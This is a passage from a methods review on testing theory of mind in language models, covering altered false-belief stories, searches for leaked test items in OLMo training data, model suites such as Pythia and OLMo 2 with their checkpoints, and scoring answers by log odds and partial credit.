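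Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. However, he tried most changes on only one story, and a model's answer to a single story can depend on trivial details. In an earlier version of the paper, he reported another wrong answer about the transparent bag, which turned out to depend on an extra space between two sentences.

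Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, systematically applied up to four such changes to each of Kosinski's 40 stories. On the unaltered stories about moved objects, GPT-4 scored 97.5%. When the containers were transparent, it scored 0%, while the older davinci-002 scored 66.7%. GPT-4 was consistently giving the answer that fitted the original story. There are only about 15 questions for each kind of change, but guessing between two options would not produce a score of 0%. A graph of scores on the original stories alone would have shown steady progress from the older model to the newer one.

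GPT-4 apparently didn't infer that someone who looks at a transparent jar of ice cream knows that it contains ice cream, so its wrong answers are less clearly due to an inability to reason about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) took 14 stories with a transparent container and added one small piece of information at a time. GPT-4 scored 20% on the original stories, and replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. In a control that differed by only a few words, she recognised what the label said, and GPT-4 scored 27%.

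Pi and colleagues report that GPT-4 improved on 13 of the 14 stories when given the helpful sentence. This is strong evidence about where the model went wrong, but weaker evidence that it can reason about beliefs, because the sentence comes close to stating what the character knows. Working out what people know from what they see is arguably part of theory of mind.

Altered stories also demand more of the reader. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did worse on them too, though not nearly as badly as the models. They also criticise the wording of some items. One story introduces a false label with "Yet, confusingly", which hints that somebody will be confused. Extra demands are a particular problem for emergence claims because they can make an ability seem to appear later than it does. Developmental psychologists have had the same problem with children, some of whom fail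 the standard false-belief task but pass simpler versions. Testers should therefore change as few words of the original story as possible, and try the altered version on people as well.

### Searching for leaked items

A model may have seen the test items, or discussions of them, during training. Newer models have had more chances to see them, and this alone can make scores rise from older models to newer ones. Shapira and colleagues noticed that the best models did better on older benchmarks, though they also suggest that researchers may have made the newer benchmarks harder.

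Trott and colleagues wrote new stories to avoid this problem, but the stories have since been online for years. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two model families whose developers publish the data. They proceeded in these steps:

1. They set aside sources that were unlikely to contain the stories, such as computer code, mathematics, Wikipedia and academic papers.
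2. For text from the web, they looked up the known addresses of the test materials in the index of Common Crawl, the archive from which much of the data comes. They got seven hits, but the archive had saved only the surrounding page and not the stories.
3. They searched the post-training data, about 437,000 samples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3, for the exact text of all 192 passages and several of the questions. The search took about 45 minutes and found nothing.

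Their conclusion that the models never saw the test is a little stronger than the search supports. An exact search misses paraphrases and translations, and a list of known addresses misses copies elsewhere. The original article also prints the Sean story in full, and they set aside academic papers, among other sources. Still, the models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers to the whole set. The models may well have learned the general pattern of such stories, which are common in writing about psychology, and no search for particular items can rule that out.

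Outsiders can't run this search on a closed model, because the developer doesn't release the training data. Jones, Trott and Bergen, in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, used an indirect test on a version of GPT-3 and found no sign of leaked items, but such a test can't replace access to the data. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-Bench, so the concern is a practical one. Hu and colleagues describe a further risk, "training away", in which a developer later trains a closed model on the items outsiders have submitted to it, so that it stops failing those items without getting better at anything else.

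Shapira and colleagues are right that a model's success is hard to interpret without its training data. Their further claim that emergence is unfalsifiable without that data seems too strong, because failure on a fair test would refute a claim of emergence whatever the training data contained. The best precaution with a closed model is to write new stories, use them once and assume afterwards that they have leaked.

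### What a false-belief score can stand for

Even a perfect score on new and well-controlled items doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same computation. They imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a red dot on its own forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot's success is not evidence that it recognises itself, and it doesn't make the test invalid for children. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about theory of mind in models arises because optimists look at the answers while sceptics look for signs of the same computation as in people.

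There is some evidence that models can pass theory of mind tests without the kind of reasoning the tests are meant to require. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small models on stories with nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks that Sally thinks. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved from 24% to 86% on questions with four levels of nesting, although its training had included at most three. But the reasoning the smaller models wrote before answering became much shorter and less meaningful. They might still have tracked beliefs internally, so this doesn't settle how they answered. It does show that a few thousand training examples can raise a score a lot without making the model larger.

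Trott and colleagues set out the possible responses without choosing between them. One is to judge models by their behaviour, since researchers have taken success on false-belief tasks as evidence that infants and apes understand beliefs, and it seems inconsistent to dismiss the same evidence from a machine. At the other extreme, some hold that a language model can't understand beliefs whatever it does, because it has no body or social life, so its success only discredits the test. No experiment could change the minds of people who hold this view. Ullman takes a position in between, that the test can be valid for people but not for models.

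Jones and colleagues accept that passing does not prove theory of mind, but they defend using tests designed for people. They argue that inventing new tasks for machines doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has checked what those tasks measure in anyone. Human tests at least come with careful controls and human results for comparison. But they also acknowledge that people who do well on one test of theory of mind don't reliably do well on others, so even in humans a false-belief score is limited evidence of a general ability.

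The most useful suggestion comes from animal research. Trott and colleagues cite the philosopher Marta Halina, who argues that the best way to test whether an animal understands what others can see is to use many different cues, such as closed eyes, a barrier or a turned head. An animal that responds the same way to all of them is probably not just reacting to one. A tester can do the same with a language model by varying how a character finds out about the move (seeing it, hearing about it, noticing the cat's tail sticking out of the box) and checking whether the answers change accordingly. If they do, the tester can claim that the model is sensitive to what characters know. Claiming that it reasons about beliefs as people do would also require evidence about its internal computations.

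## Choosing model families, checkpoints and repeated runs

Good test items can't isolate the effect of scale if the models also differ in other ways, as Kosinski's and Hagendorff's did. A proper test needs models of several sizes trained on the same text in the same order. It also needs checkpoints saved during training, to show when an ability appears, and repeated runs with different seeds (random starting points), to show how much runs of the same model differ by chance. The public suites with repeated runs stop at about 400 million parameters, which is too small for most psychological tests. Testers usually have to combine suites and keep track of what each one leaves uncontrolled.

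### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models designed for this kind of research, in eight sizes: 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Each model trained for 143,000 steps, processing a batch of about 2.1 million tokens and then adjusting its parameters once per step, for a total of 299.9 billion tokens. The text came from the Pile, a public collection of English writing, and every model received the same batches in the same order. A second copy of the suite was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates.

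The developers saved each model before training, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every 1,000 steps. That makes 154 checkpoints per model. They also published a tool that reconstructs the exact contents of any batch.

The Pythia models still differ in more than size. Larger ones were trained with a lower learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The model with 1 billion parameters has 16 layers, while the one with 410 million has 24. A small dip in scores at a single size may therefore come from that model's design.

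The models are named for their total parameter counts, but Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and the network's internal numbers. Only 19 million of the smallest model's 70 million parameters lie outside the embeddings. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total parameters and 600 times by the recommended count, so the same rise in scores looks more gradual when embeddings are left out.

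Pythia is still the best choice for tracing an effect back to the training text. In one case study, Biderman and colleagues found that, from about 65,000 steps, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more answered better when the relevant terms were common in the Pile. Smaller models and earlier checkpoints largely did not show this effect. In another case study, they retrained models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of the text, which reduced gender bias on a benchmark.

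The suite also takes little compute to use. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models handle ambiguous words, covered all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model that the developers added later, with some of the work done on a laptop.

Pythia's main weakness for social tasks is that it was trained on only 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what newer models train on. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) found that Pythia models stayed at chance in a false-belief study, whatever their size. Similar scores across Pythia sizes are therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

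### Repeated runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of chance in *PolyPythias* by training five small Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, nine more times each with new seeds. Including the original runs, there are ten runs per size. Each seed changes both the starting parameters and the composition of the batches, so the runs don't show which matters more.

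Average accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but answers to individual questions often differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. On two sets of science questions, it settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, two runs with a kappa of 0.5 give the same answer to five questions in eight. Whether a small model "passes" a particular story may therefore depend on the seed.

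In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. A researcher with only one run of this size would have had a one in five chance of getting an unstable one, and might have mistaken its low score for an effect of model size.

At the four smaller sizes, accuracy on some tasks also fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 training steps. A claim that a small model lacks an ability is therefore worth checking against the model's earlier checkpoints, because it may have had a weak form of the ability and lost it.

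On four of the eight benchmarks in the study, even the largest of these models did no better than guessing, so the suite is probably not suitable for studying how false-belief ability develops. A tester can still use it to measure how much the log odds on a false-belief item vary by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, but the checkpoints from those runs are not public. With a single large run, a tester can measure how much scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. This probably understates the difference between seeds, because neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training.

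### Suites trained on trillions of tokens

The Allen Institute for AI develops the OLMo models and publishes their data, code and checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor. OLMo 2 is the better choice for studying the effect of size because it comes in four sizes, while OLMo 3 comes in only two, which is too few to show the shape of a curve.

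Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) describe another open project in *LLM360*. They divided the training text of their model Amber into 360 equal parts and released 360 checkpoints, about one per 3.5 billion tokens. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a fully open model with 65 billion parameters. K2 is almost ten times the size of Amber, but the two are separate projects rather than two sizes of one family.

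In the table, SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning trains it with rewards for its own answers. Parc is a set of small models with three different network designs. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained them for *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, the study described at the end of this section.

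| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Seeds per size | Post-training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion (8 sizes) | 300 billion at every size | 154 per run | 1 | None |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million (5 sizes) | 300 billion at every size | 154 per run | 10 | None |
| Parc | 130 to 169 million (3 designs) | About 2 billion | 73 per run | 6 | None |
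| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360 | 1 | Chat and safety versions |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4.05, 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | Thousands in all | 1 | SFT, preference tuning, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | About 6.1 and 5.7 trillion | All intermediate ones | 1 | The same three, in separate versions for chat and for reasoning |

Cerebras-GPT, which the chip company Cerebras released in 2023, has seven sizes from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Cerebras trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest processed more than a hundred times as much text as the smallest. This ratio uses computation efficiently, but model size and the amount of training text increase together, so comparing the finished models cannot separate the effects of the two.

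Ettinger and colleagues also name Marin (8 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) among recent releases with open training data. Either could be used to repeat a result from OLMo in another family, but two sizes are too few to draw a curve across sizes.

### Four horizontal axes

A graph of scores against scale can have parameters, tokens, computation or loss on its horizontal axis. A common estimate of training computation, which Walsh and colleagues use, is

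computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the result is a number of arithmetic operations. The table applies it to two finished Pythia models and two checkpoints of OLMo 2.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Pythia 12B | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² |
| OLMo 2 7B, early checkpoint | 7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²² |
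| OLMo 2 7B, end of pretraining | 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ |

OLMo 2 7B has fewer parameters than Pythia 12B but was trained with more computation. If it scores higher, the score will fall with scale on a graph against parameters and rise on a graph against computation, so readers could draw opposite conclusions from two correct graphs.

The early OLMo 2 checkpoint is a useful control because it matches Pythia 6.9B in parameters, tokens and computation. If OLMo 2 did better at that point, its data or design would have to be the reason. Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2's false-belief scores rose only late in pretraining, which fits their view that Pythia was trained on too little text. The match is imperfect because OLMo 2 had barely begun training at the token count where Pythia finished.

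All Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so training computation is proportional to parameter count and it hardly matters which of the two is used as the scale axis. In OLMo 2, the larger models were also trained on more text. The 13-billion-parameter model has 1.9 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model but used 2.6 times as much computation. Anyone who reports a sharp change between two models should name the axis and say by what factor the models differ on it.

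Comparing checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens removes most of this confound. This is fairly easy with the OLMo 2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The developers planned all three learning-rate schedules for 5 trillion tokens, but stopped pretraining the two smaller models at about 4 trillion. These can be compared with the 13-billion model's checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens, which was at the same point in its schedule. The peak learning rates still differ between sizes.

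Loss combines the effects of model size and training text in a single number, and when Du and colleagues plotted scores against it, models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve. But loss per token depends on the tokenizer, and Pythia and OLMo 2 use different tokenizers. To compare families, a tester can measure each model's total loss in bits on the same new text and divide it by the number of bytes in the text. Ettinger and colleagues use this measure, bits per byte, to score answers.

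### Which checkpoints to test

Evenly spaced checkpoints are a fixed number of tokens apart, while with logarithmic spacing the token count grows by a fixed factor from one checkpoint to the next. Almost half of Pythia's 154 checkpoints come from the second half of training. Even spacing works well for studying late changes, but it can miss changes in the first few thousand steps.

Logarithmic spacing leaves large gaps between checkpoints late in training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, spaced logarithmically between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. Each checkpoint was trained on about 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before, so the last gap runs from roughly 1.6 to 4 trillion. An ability that appeared suddenly at 2 trillion tokens would look the same as one that grew steadily over the whole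 gap. It makes sense to begin with logarithmic spacing and then test more checkpoints wherever the score changes.

A test of emergence also needs small models that perform poorly, because these are the models supposed to lack the ability. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excluded Pythia models below 410 million parameters for poor performance, which is reasonable for a study of the order in which models learn skills.

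Tokens are a safer unit than steps for comparing checkpoints, because the same number of steps can cover different amounts of text in models of different sizes. In OLMo 2, a step covers about 2.1 million tokens in the 1-billion-parameter model, 4.2 million in the 7-billion model and 8.4 million in the two larger ones. In OLMo 3, the step count also restarts with each stage of training.

Checkpoint files also need to be checked for duplicates, which would look like a plateau on a graph of scores across training. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that 10 of 40 checkpoints of BLOOM, an older open family, were apparent duplicates under different step numbers. The researchers dropped both members of each pair because they couldn't tell which step number was right.

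### Why a checkpoint is not a smaller model

An early checkpoint of a large model may not be a good substitute for a small model, because the two can have different strengths even if their loss is the same. For example, after about 12,000 steps, Pythia 12B has used as much computation as Pythia 1B uses in its whole training. But it has processed only 25 billion tokens instead of 300 billion, and it has twelve times as many parameters.

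An intermediate checkpoint also differs from a model of the same size that finished training on less text. The learning rate usually rises to a peak early in training and then falls slowly, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is saved while updates are still large, which leaves some noise in the parameters. If the developers had planned to stop there, they would have lowered the learning rate sooner and probably reached a lower loss. *EvoLM* (2025) lists evaluations based on intermediate checkpoints among the weaknesses of earlier research, and trains its own suite of models under controlled conditions.

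Tests of very early checkpoints can also miss information that the model already has but its readout can't yet use. The readout is the last part of the network, which turns the internal state into scores for each possible next token. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that after 1,000 training steps, Pythia 1B wrongly preferred "is" to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When they kept the same internal state but swapped in the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. This matters for abilities that appear in the first few per cent of training, but it is less likely to explain false-belief scores, which rise much later.

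### Mid-training, merging and post-training

Many developers now end pretraining with a short stage called mid-training, which uses selected web pages, mathematics and instructions with answers. In OLMo 2, this stage also lowers the learning rate to zero. Mid-training can make an ability appear to emerge suddenly.

*How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on how-to procedures. The model's score rose from 8.8 to 10.4 over the last 780 billion tokens of pretraining, then to 22.3 after mid-training, although each mid-training run used only 50 billion tokens. A graph of score against tokens would therefore rise almost vertically at the end, because of the change in data and learning rate rather than the small amount of extra text.

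Walsh and colleagues report that mid-training improved results by 37% for the 1-billion-parameter model but by only 12% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Finished models will therefore tend to show a smaller effect of size than they did at the end of pretraining.

The final OLMo 2 base models with 7 billion or more parameters are averages of several mid-training runs. For the 7-billion model, the developers ran mid-training three times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting parameters. The larger models are averages of four runs. No training run produced these averaged parameters, so each averaged model belongs on a graph as a separate point, not at the end of the training curve. The published token totals count every parallel run, so the 7-billion model's figure of 4.05 trillion includes three runs of 50 billion, although the model in each run was trained on only 3.95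 trillion.

Even a base model may have trained on the output of other models. Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and written-out reasoning to OLMo 3's mid-training data, some of it generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. If OLMo 3 does well on a social task, it will therefore be hard to argue that the ability is a by-product of predicting ordinary text. A checkpoint from before mid-training is a better test of that claim.

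Post-trained models of different sizes should all be at the same training stage when they appear on one graph. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the matching stages for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and records the exact version of every file. Recording versions is useful because models can be replaced after release. The Allen Institute had to retrain its first OLMo 2 chat models after discovering that they prepared text for the tokenizer differently from the base models. Training can also differ between sizes at the same stage. For example, preference tuning for the 13-billion model included a set of prompts that the 7-billion model didn't get.

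Models that share a training history are not independent evidence. Four sizes of OLMo 2 at four stages each (base, SFT, preference-tuned and final) make 16 models but only four pretraining runs. The formula for related test passages in the previous section also applies here. If the scores of models from the same run correlate at 0.8, the 16 models count as about 4.7 independent ones. A regression that treats them as 16 independent models will give far too small a margin of error for the effect of size. Treating hundreds of checkpoints from a few runs as independent causes the same problem.

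### Whether training phases repeat

Most suites have only one run at the sizes that matter, so researchers need to know whether a pattern found in one family would appear in another. Michaelov and colleagues examined this for word prediction in general. They tested 1,418 combinations of model, seed and checkpoint from Pythia, PolyPythias, an older set of GPT-2 models and Parc. This let them compare transformers (the usual design for language models) with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. The 18 Parc models were all trained on the same text in the same order.

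For more than 110,000 words in ordinary sentences, the researchers measured how well three simple quantities predict the log probability that a model gives a word. One is how common the word is. Another, its 5-gram probability, is how often it follows the preceding four words in a large collection of text. The last is how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. A regression on the three showed the same phases in every model:

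1. The model's predictions come to depend strongly on how common a word is. At the peak of this phase, the three quantities explain between 86% and 98% of the variance in log probability.
2. The influence of word frequency falls, and that of the preceding four words rises.
3. The changes slow down and the influences settle. The three quantities still explain at least half of the variance, even in the largest models.

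The phases were nearly identical across seeds. In Parc, from step 80 onwards, the log probabilities of any two models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even when the models had different designs.

The timing of the phases varied much more. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the order was reversed in the GPT-2 models. Counting tokens instead of steps didn't make the timing match across families, because the models in the other suites generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia while processing only a quarter as many tokens per step.

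The phases matter for psychological items because they affect the log odds between two answers. In the first phase, a model tends to give "box" a higher probability than "basket" in any story, just because "box" is the more common word.

These results concern word prediction, and the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the results don't show that social abilities develop in the same order in every model family. But if even such basic phases begin at different token counts in different families, other models will probably start to pass a false-belief test at a different token count than OLMo 2 does.

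## Scoring answers by probability and by partial credit

A good score has to separate the effect of a story from a model's general tendencies, such as favoring common words. With an open model, a tester can read the probability of each candidate answer and compare these probabilities across matched stories. With closed models and models that reason before answering, the tester often has only written answers, which need other kinds of partial credit.

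### From a passage to log odds

For the false-belief story about John and the cat, the procedure has five steps:

1. Feed the model the passage up to the last word before the answer: "John will look for the cat in the". Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the text should end with "the" and not with a space.
2. Read the log probability of the first token of each candidate, "basket" and "box".
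3. If a candidate has more than one token, add its first token to the passage, read the log probability of the next one, and sum the values.
4. Correct for the chance that the tokens are only the beginning of a longer word.
5. Subtract the log probability of the wrong answer from that of the correct one. The result is the log odds.

Summing log probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities. If "wardrobe" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.9, the whole word has a probability of 0.018. Trott and colleagues sum in this way. Some testers average the log probabilities instead, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, summed for number puzzles but averaged for word problems with answers such as "$10.00" and "$1.50". Averaging can reverse a result. It scores "wardrobe"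 at 0.13, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is higher than the score of a one-token word with a probability of 0.05, although the model is nearly three times as likely to produce the one-token word. For one-word answers, summing is better because it gives the probability of the whole word.

The correction in step 4 comes from Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. Many tokenizers mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the probability of the token "basket" includes the cases in which the model would go on to write "basketball". The corrected probability is

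*P*(word) = *P*(its tokens) × *P*(a new word begins after them) / *P*(a new word begins before them)

Both candidates follow the same text, so they have the same denominator, which cancels out of the log odds. That leaves only the chance that each word ends where it should. A full stop usually has no space before it, so the code must also count punctuation as the end of a word.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues applied this correction in their study of false beliefs but recorded only which location had the higher probability, so their accuracies don't show how strongly a model preferred one location over the other.

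### Two worked items

Here are the scores for two items, with logarithms to base 2.

| | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct word | 0.012 | 0.0018 |
| Probability of the wrong word | 0.004 | 0.0020 |
| Log odds | 1.58 | −0.15 |
| Share of the correct word | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

For the first item, the calculations are

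log odds = log₂(0.012 / 0.004) = 1.58

share = 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.004) = 0.75

Brier score = (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

The log odds here use base 2, so a value of 1 means that the correct word is twice as probable as the wrong one. Natural logarithms give values 0.69 times as large. A model with no preference has log odds of 0, a share of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.5. The second item's scores are close to these, so it is a near tie. Its accuracy score is the same as for an item on which the model gives the wrong word a thousand times the probability of the correct one.

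The correction for longer words also matters most when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose the correct word in the second item is "box", and the probability that the word ends there, rather than continuing into a longer one, is 0.95 for "box" and 0.80 for "basket". The correction adds log₂(0.95 / 0.80), or about 0.25, to the log odds. This raises them from −0.15 to 0.10 and changes the answer from wrong to right.

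With two options, the log odds, the share and the Brier score contain the same information about a single item, but they behave differently when averaged over items. When the log odds rise from 5 to 10, the Brier score improves by less than 0.002, so it barely reflects progress on items the model already gets right. With log odds, a few extreme items can dominate the mean. If 39 items have log odds of 0 and one has 20, the mean is 0.5, so the individual items are worth plotting too. Item response theory can also use the share as input instead of a right or wrong answer.

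None of these scores shows how much probability the two words have together. In the first item they have 1.6%, and the rest is on other words, such as "kitchen" or "living". A very low total suggests that the model did not predict either location, so a tester should report it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, scored an item by its probabilities only if the lettered options together had at least half of the total. That minimum is reasonable for lettered options but far too strict for an open sentence.

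### Why the wrong answers make scores hard to forecast

Dividing by the total for the options makes a score more meaningful but less predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this in their study of forecasting, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They followed multiple-choice scores through a chain of calculations:

log probability of the correct answer → its probability → its share among the options → accuracy or Brier score

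The five model families were Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, the first OLMo models, INCITE and LLM360. Turning log probabilities into probabilities did not change the correlation between scores and training computation, because the researchers compared ranks and the conversion leaves the models in the same order. Turning probabilities into shares lowered the proportion of science questions whose scores had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation, from about 90% to 40%. The proportion did not recover with the Brier score, and it was lower still with accuracy.

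The cause is the probability of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 among the others. It answers correctly if each of them gets 0.2, but wrongly if one gets all 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together as computation grows, but that for any given probability of the correct answer, the total probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out these fluctuations, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them can overtake the correct answer.

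In the same example, the ordinary Brier score is 0.48 when the wrong options split the remaining probability equally and 0.72 when one of them has all of it. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* uses a version that depends only on the probability of the correct option, on the grounds that no particular spread over the wrong options is a sign of greater ability. This version gives 0.36 in both cases, although the most probable option is correct in the first case and wrong in the second. With this version, scores on arithmetic and on the exam benchmark MMLU still rose sharply at a certain scale, while the curve for a set of Persian reading questions became smooth.

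Part of the poor result for accuracy is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a question changes from wrong to right once as computation grows, and that a share *q* of the models get it right. With many models, the correlation between accuracy and the rank order of computation is then

√(3*q*(1 − *q*))

The correlation is above 0.75 only if *q* is between a quarter and three quarters. A question that only the largest tenth of models answer correctly has a correlation of 0.52, even though size fully determines which models get it right. This effect doesn't explain the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because shares are continuous.

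### Comparing matched stories

The log probability of the correct answer follows scale most closely, but it is a poor measure of social ability because the log probability of the wrong answer can rise too. The next table shows results for four imaginary models on the story about John and its true-belief control. The log odds compare "basket" with "box" in both stories, so they should be positive for the false-belief story and negative for the control.

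| Model | False belief: "basket", "box" | Log odds | True belief: "basket", "box" | Log odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30, 0.30 | 0 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.30, 0.10 | 1.58 | 0.30, 0.10 | 1.58 | 0 |
| D | 0.15, 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.04, 0.36 | −3.17 | 2.43 |

The only thing model B has learned that model A hasn't is that some location comes next. Model C prefers the first location whatever John saw, so it passes the false-belief story and fails the control. Model D fails the false-belief story and passes the control. C and D both have an accuracy of 50%, but only D responds to what John knows.

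The difference in log odds is the most informative score here because it removes any preference that is equally strong in both stories, such as one for the more common word. However, it measures only how sensitive the model is to the character's knowledge. Trott and colleagues test for this sensitivity, and a model can pass their test while answering many items wrongly. A graph of the difference should therefore appear alongside accuracy in each condition.

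The difference also grows when a model becomes more confident. If every log odds value in the last row doubled, the difference would rise from 2.43 to 4.87, but no answer would change. Post-training can have this effect. Reblitz-Richardson found a small increase in one measure after OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage, but could no longer detect it after dividing by the spread of each checkpoint's outputs. A simple adjustment for false-belief items is to divide the mean difference by its standard deviation across scenarios. If a jump appears only before the adjustment, greater confidence is the more likely explanation.

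### Reading probabilities or asking a question

A tester can ask a model a question instead of measuring how it would continue a sentence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on knowledge of language. One test compared the probabilities a model assigned to "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". Another version presented "The archer released the" as the beginning of an English sentence and asked the model which of the two words was more likely to come next. Both versions require the same knowledge, but in the second the model must also understand the question and report its own prediction.

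Hu and Levy tried three kinds of prompt on six models, from one with 80 million parameters to versions of GPT-3.5. Reading the models' probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case. Prompting and reading probabilities agreed less on individual items when the task and its prompt were less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy argue that failure on a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. This weakens any claim that small models lack an ability when the only evidence is their poor answers to questions. But the models are now old, and the study included no chat models and no worked examples in its prompts.

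Hu and Frank tested whether harder evaluation methods lower small models' performance more than large models'. They used 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, they compared measuring the model's probabilities directly with asking it questions about language. For number puzzles and word problems with a tempting wrong answer, they compared having the model choose between fixed answers with having it write its own. The gap between the easier and harder methods generally shrank as models grew, though it stayed fairly flat across the Pythia models. The statistical test supported the overall trend for every task except the word problems.

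Guessing could produce some of this pattern. A model that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 5% when it has to write the answers, but 52.5% when it chooses between two options. A model that knows 80% will score 80% and 90%. Hu and Frank measure the gap as a difference in the log odds of accuracy, which in this example falls from 4.4 to 1.2 (in base 2), even though neither model has trouble writing answers. The word prediction results are more convincing because they compare log probabilities, which guessing doesn't raise. Hu and Frank also followed one OLMo model with 7 billion parameters through training. Its direct word predictions soon levelled off, while its predictions in reply to a question kept improving. Testing it only with questions would have made the ability seem to develop later than it did.

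Neither study included false-belief stories. Trott and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with 21 post-trained models, which averaged 59.4% when completing the sentence and 62% when answering a question. The best models did not improve. The question version also added each model's chat format, so either change could explain the gain. The researchers prepared a version with the chat format and the original sentence, which could separate the two effects, but they left it out of the reported comparison. They also supplied the beginning of the reply, "David thinks the wine is in the", and read the probabilities of the next word. This is a useful compromise because the model is asked a question but researchers can still calculate log odds.

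Which method is fairer depends partly on how one defines an ability. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, a distinction that linguists make for people. They also cite the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, since extra time would not help it correct a mistake. Scoring by probability is the better test of a claim that small models lack an ability, because it is less demanding and so gives them the best chance to show it. To test a claim about how a chatbot treats its users, the tester has to prompt the chatbot and score its answers.

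### The effect of the chat template

Post-trained models expect a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Leaving it out can reverse the sign of a result. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much more probability a model gave to breaking a rule when it played a character than when it judged that character from outside. For stories without any temptation, the difference for OLMo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning was −0.019 without the template and 0.033 with it. The model seemed more cautious as an actor than as a judge without the template, but less cautious with it.

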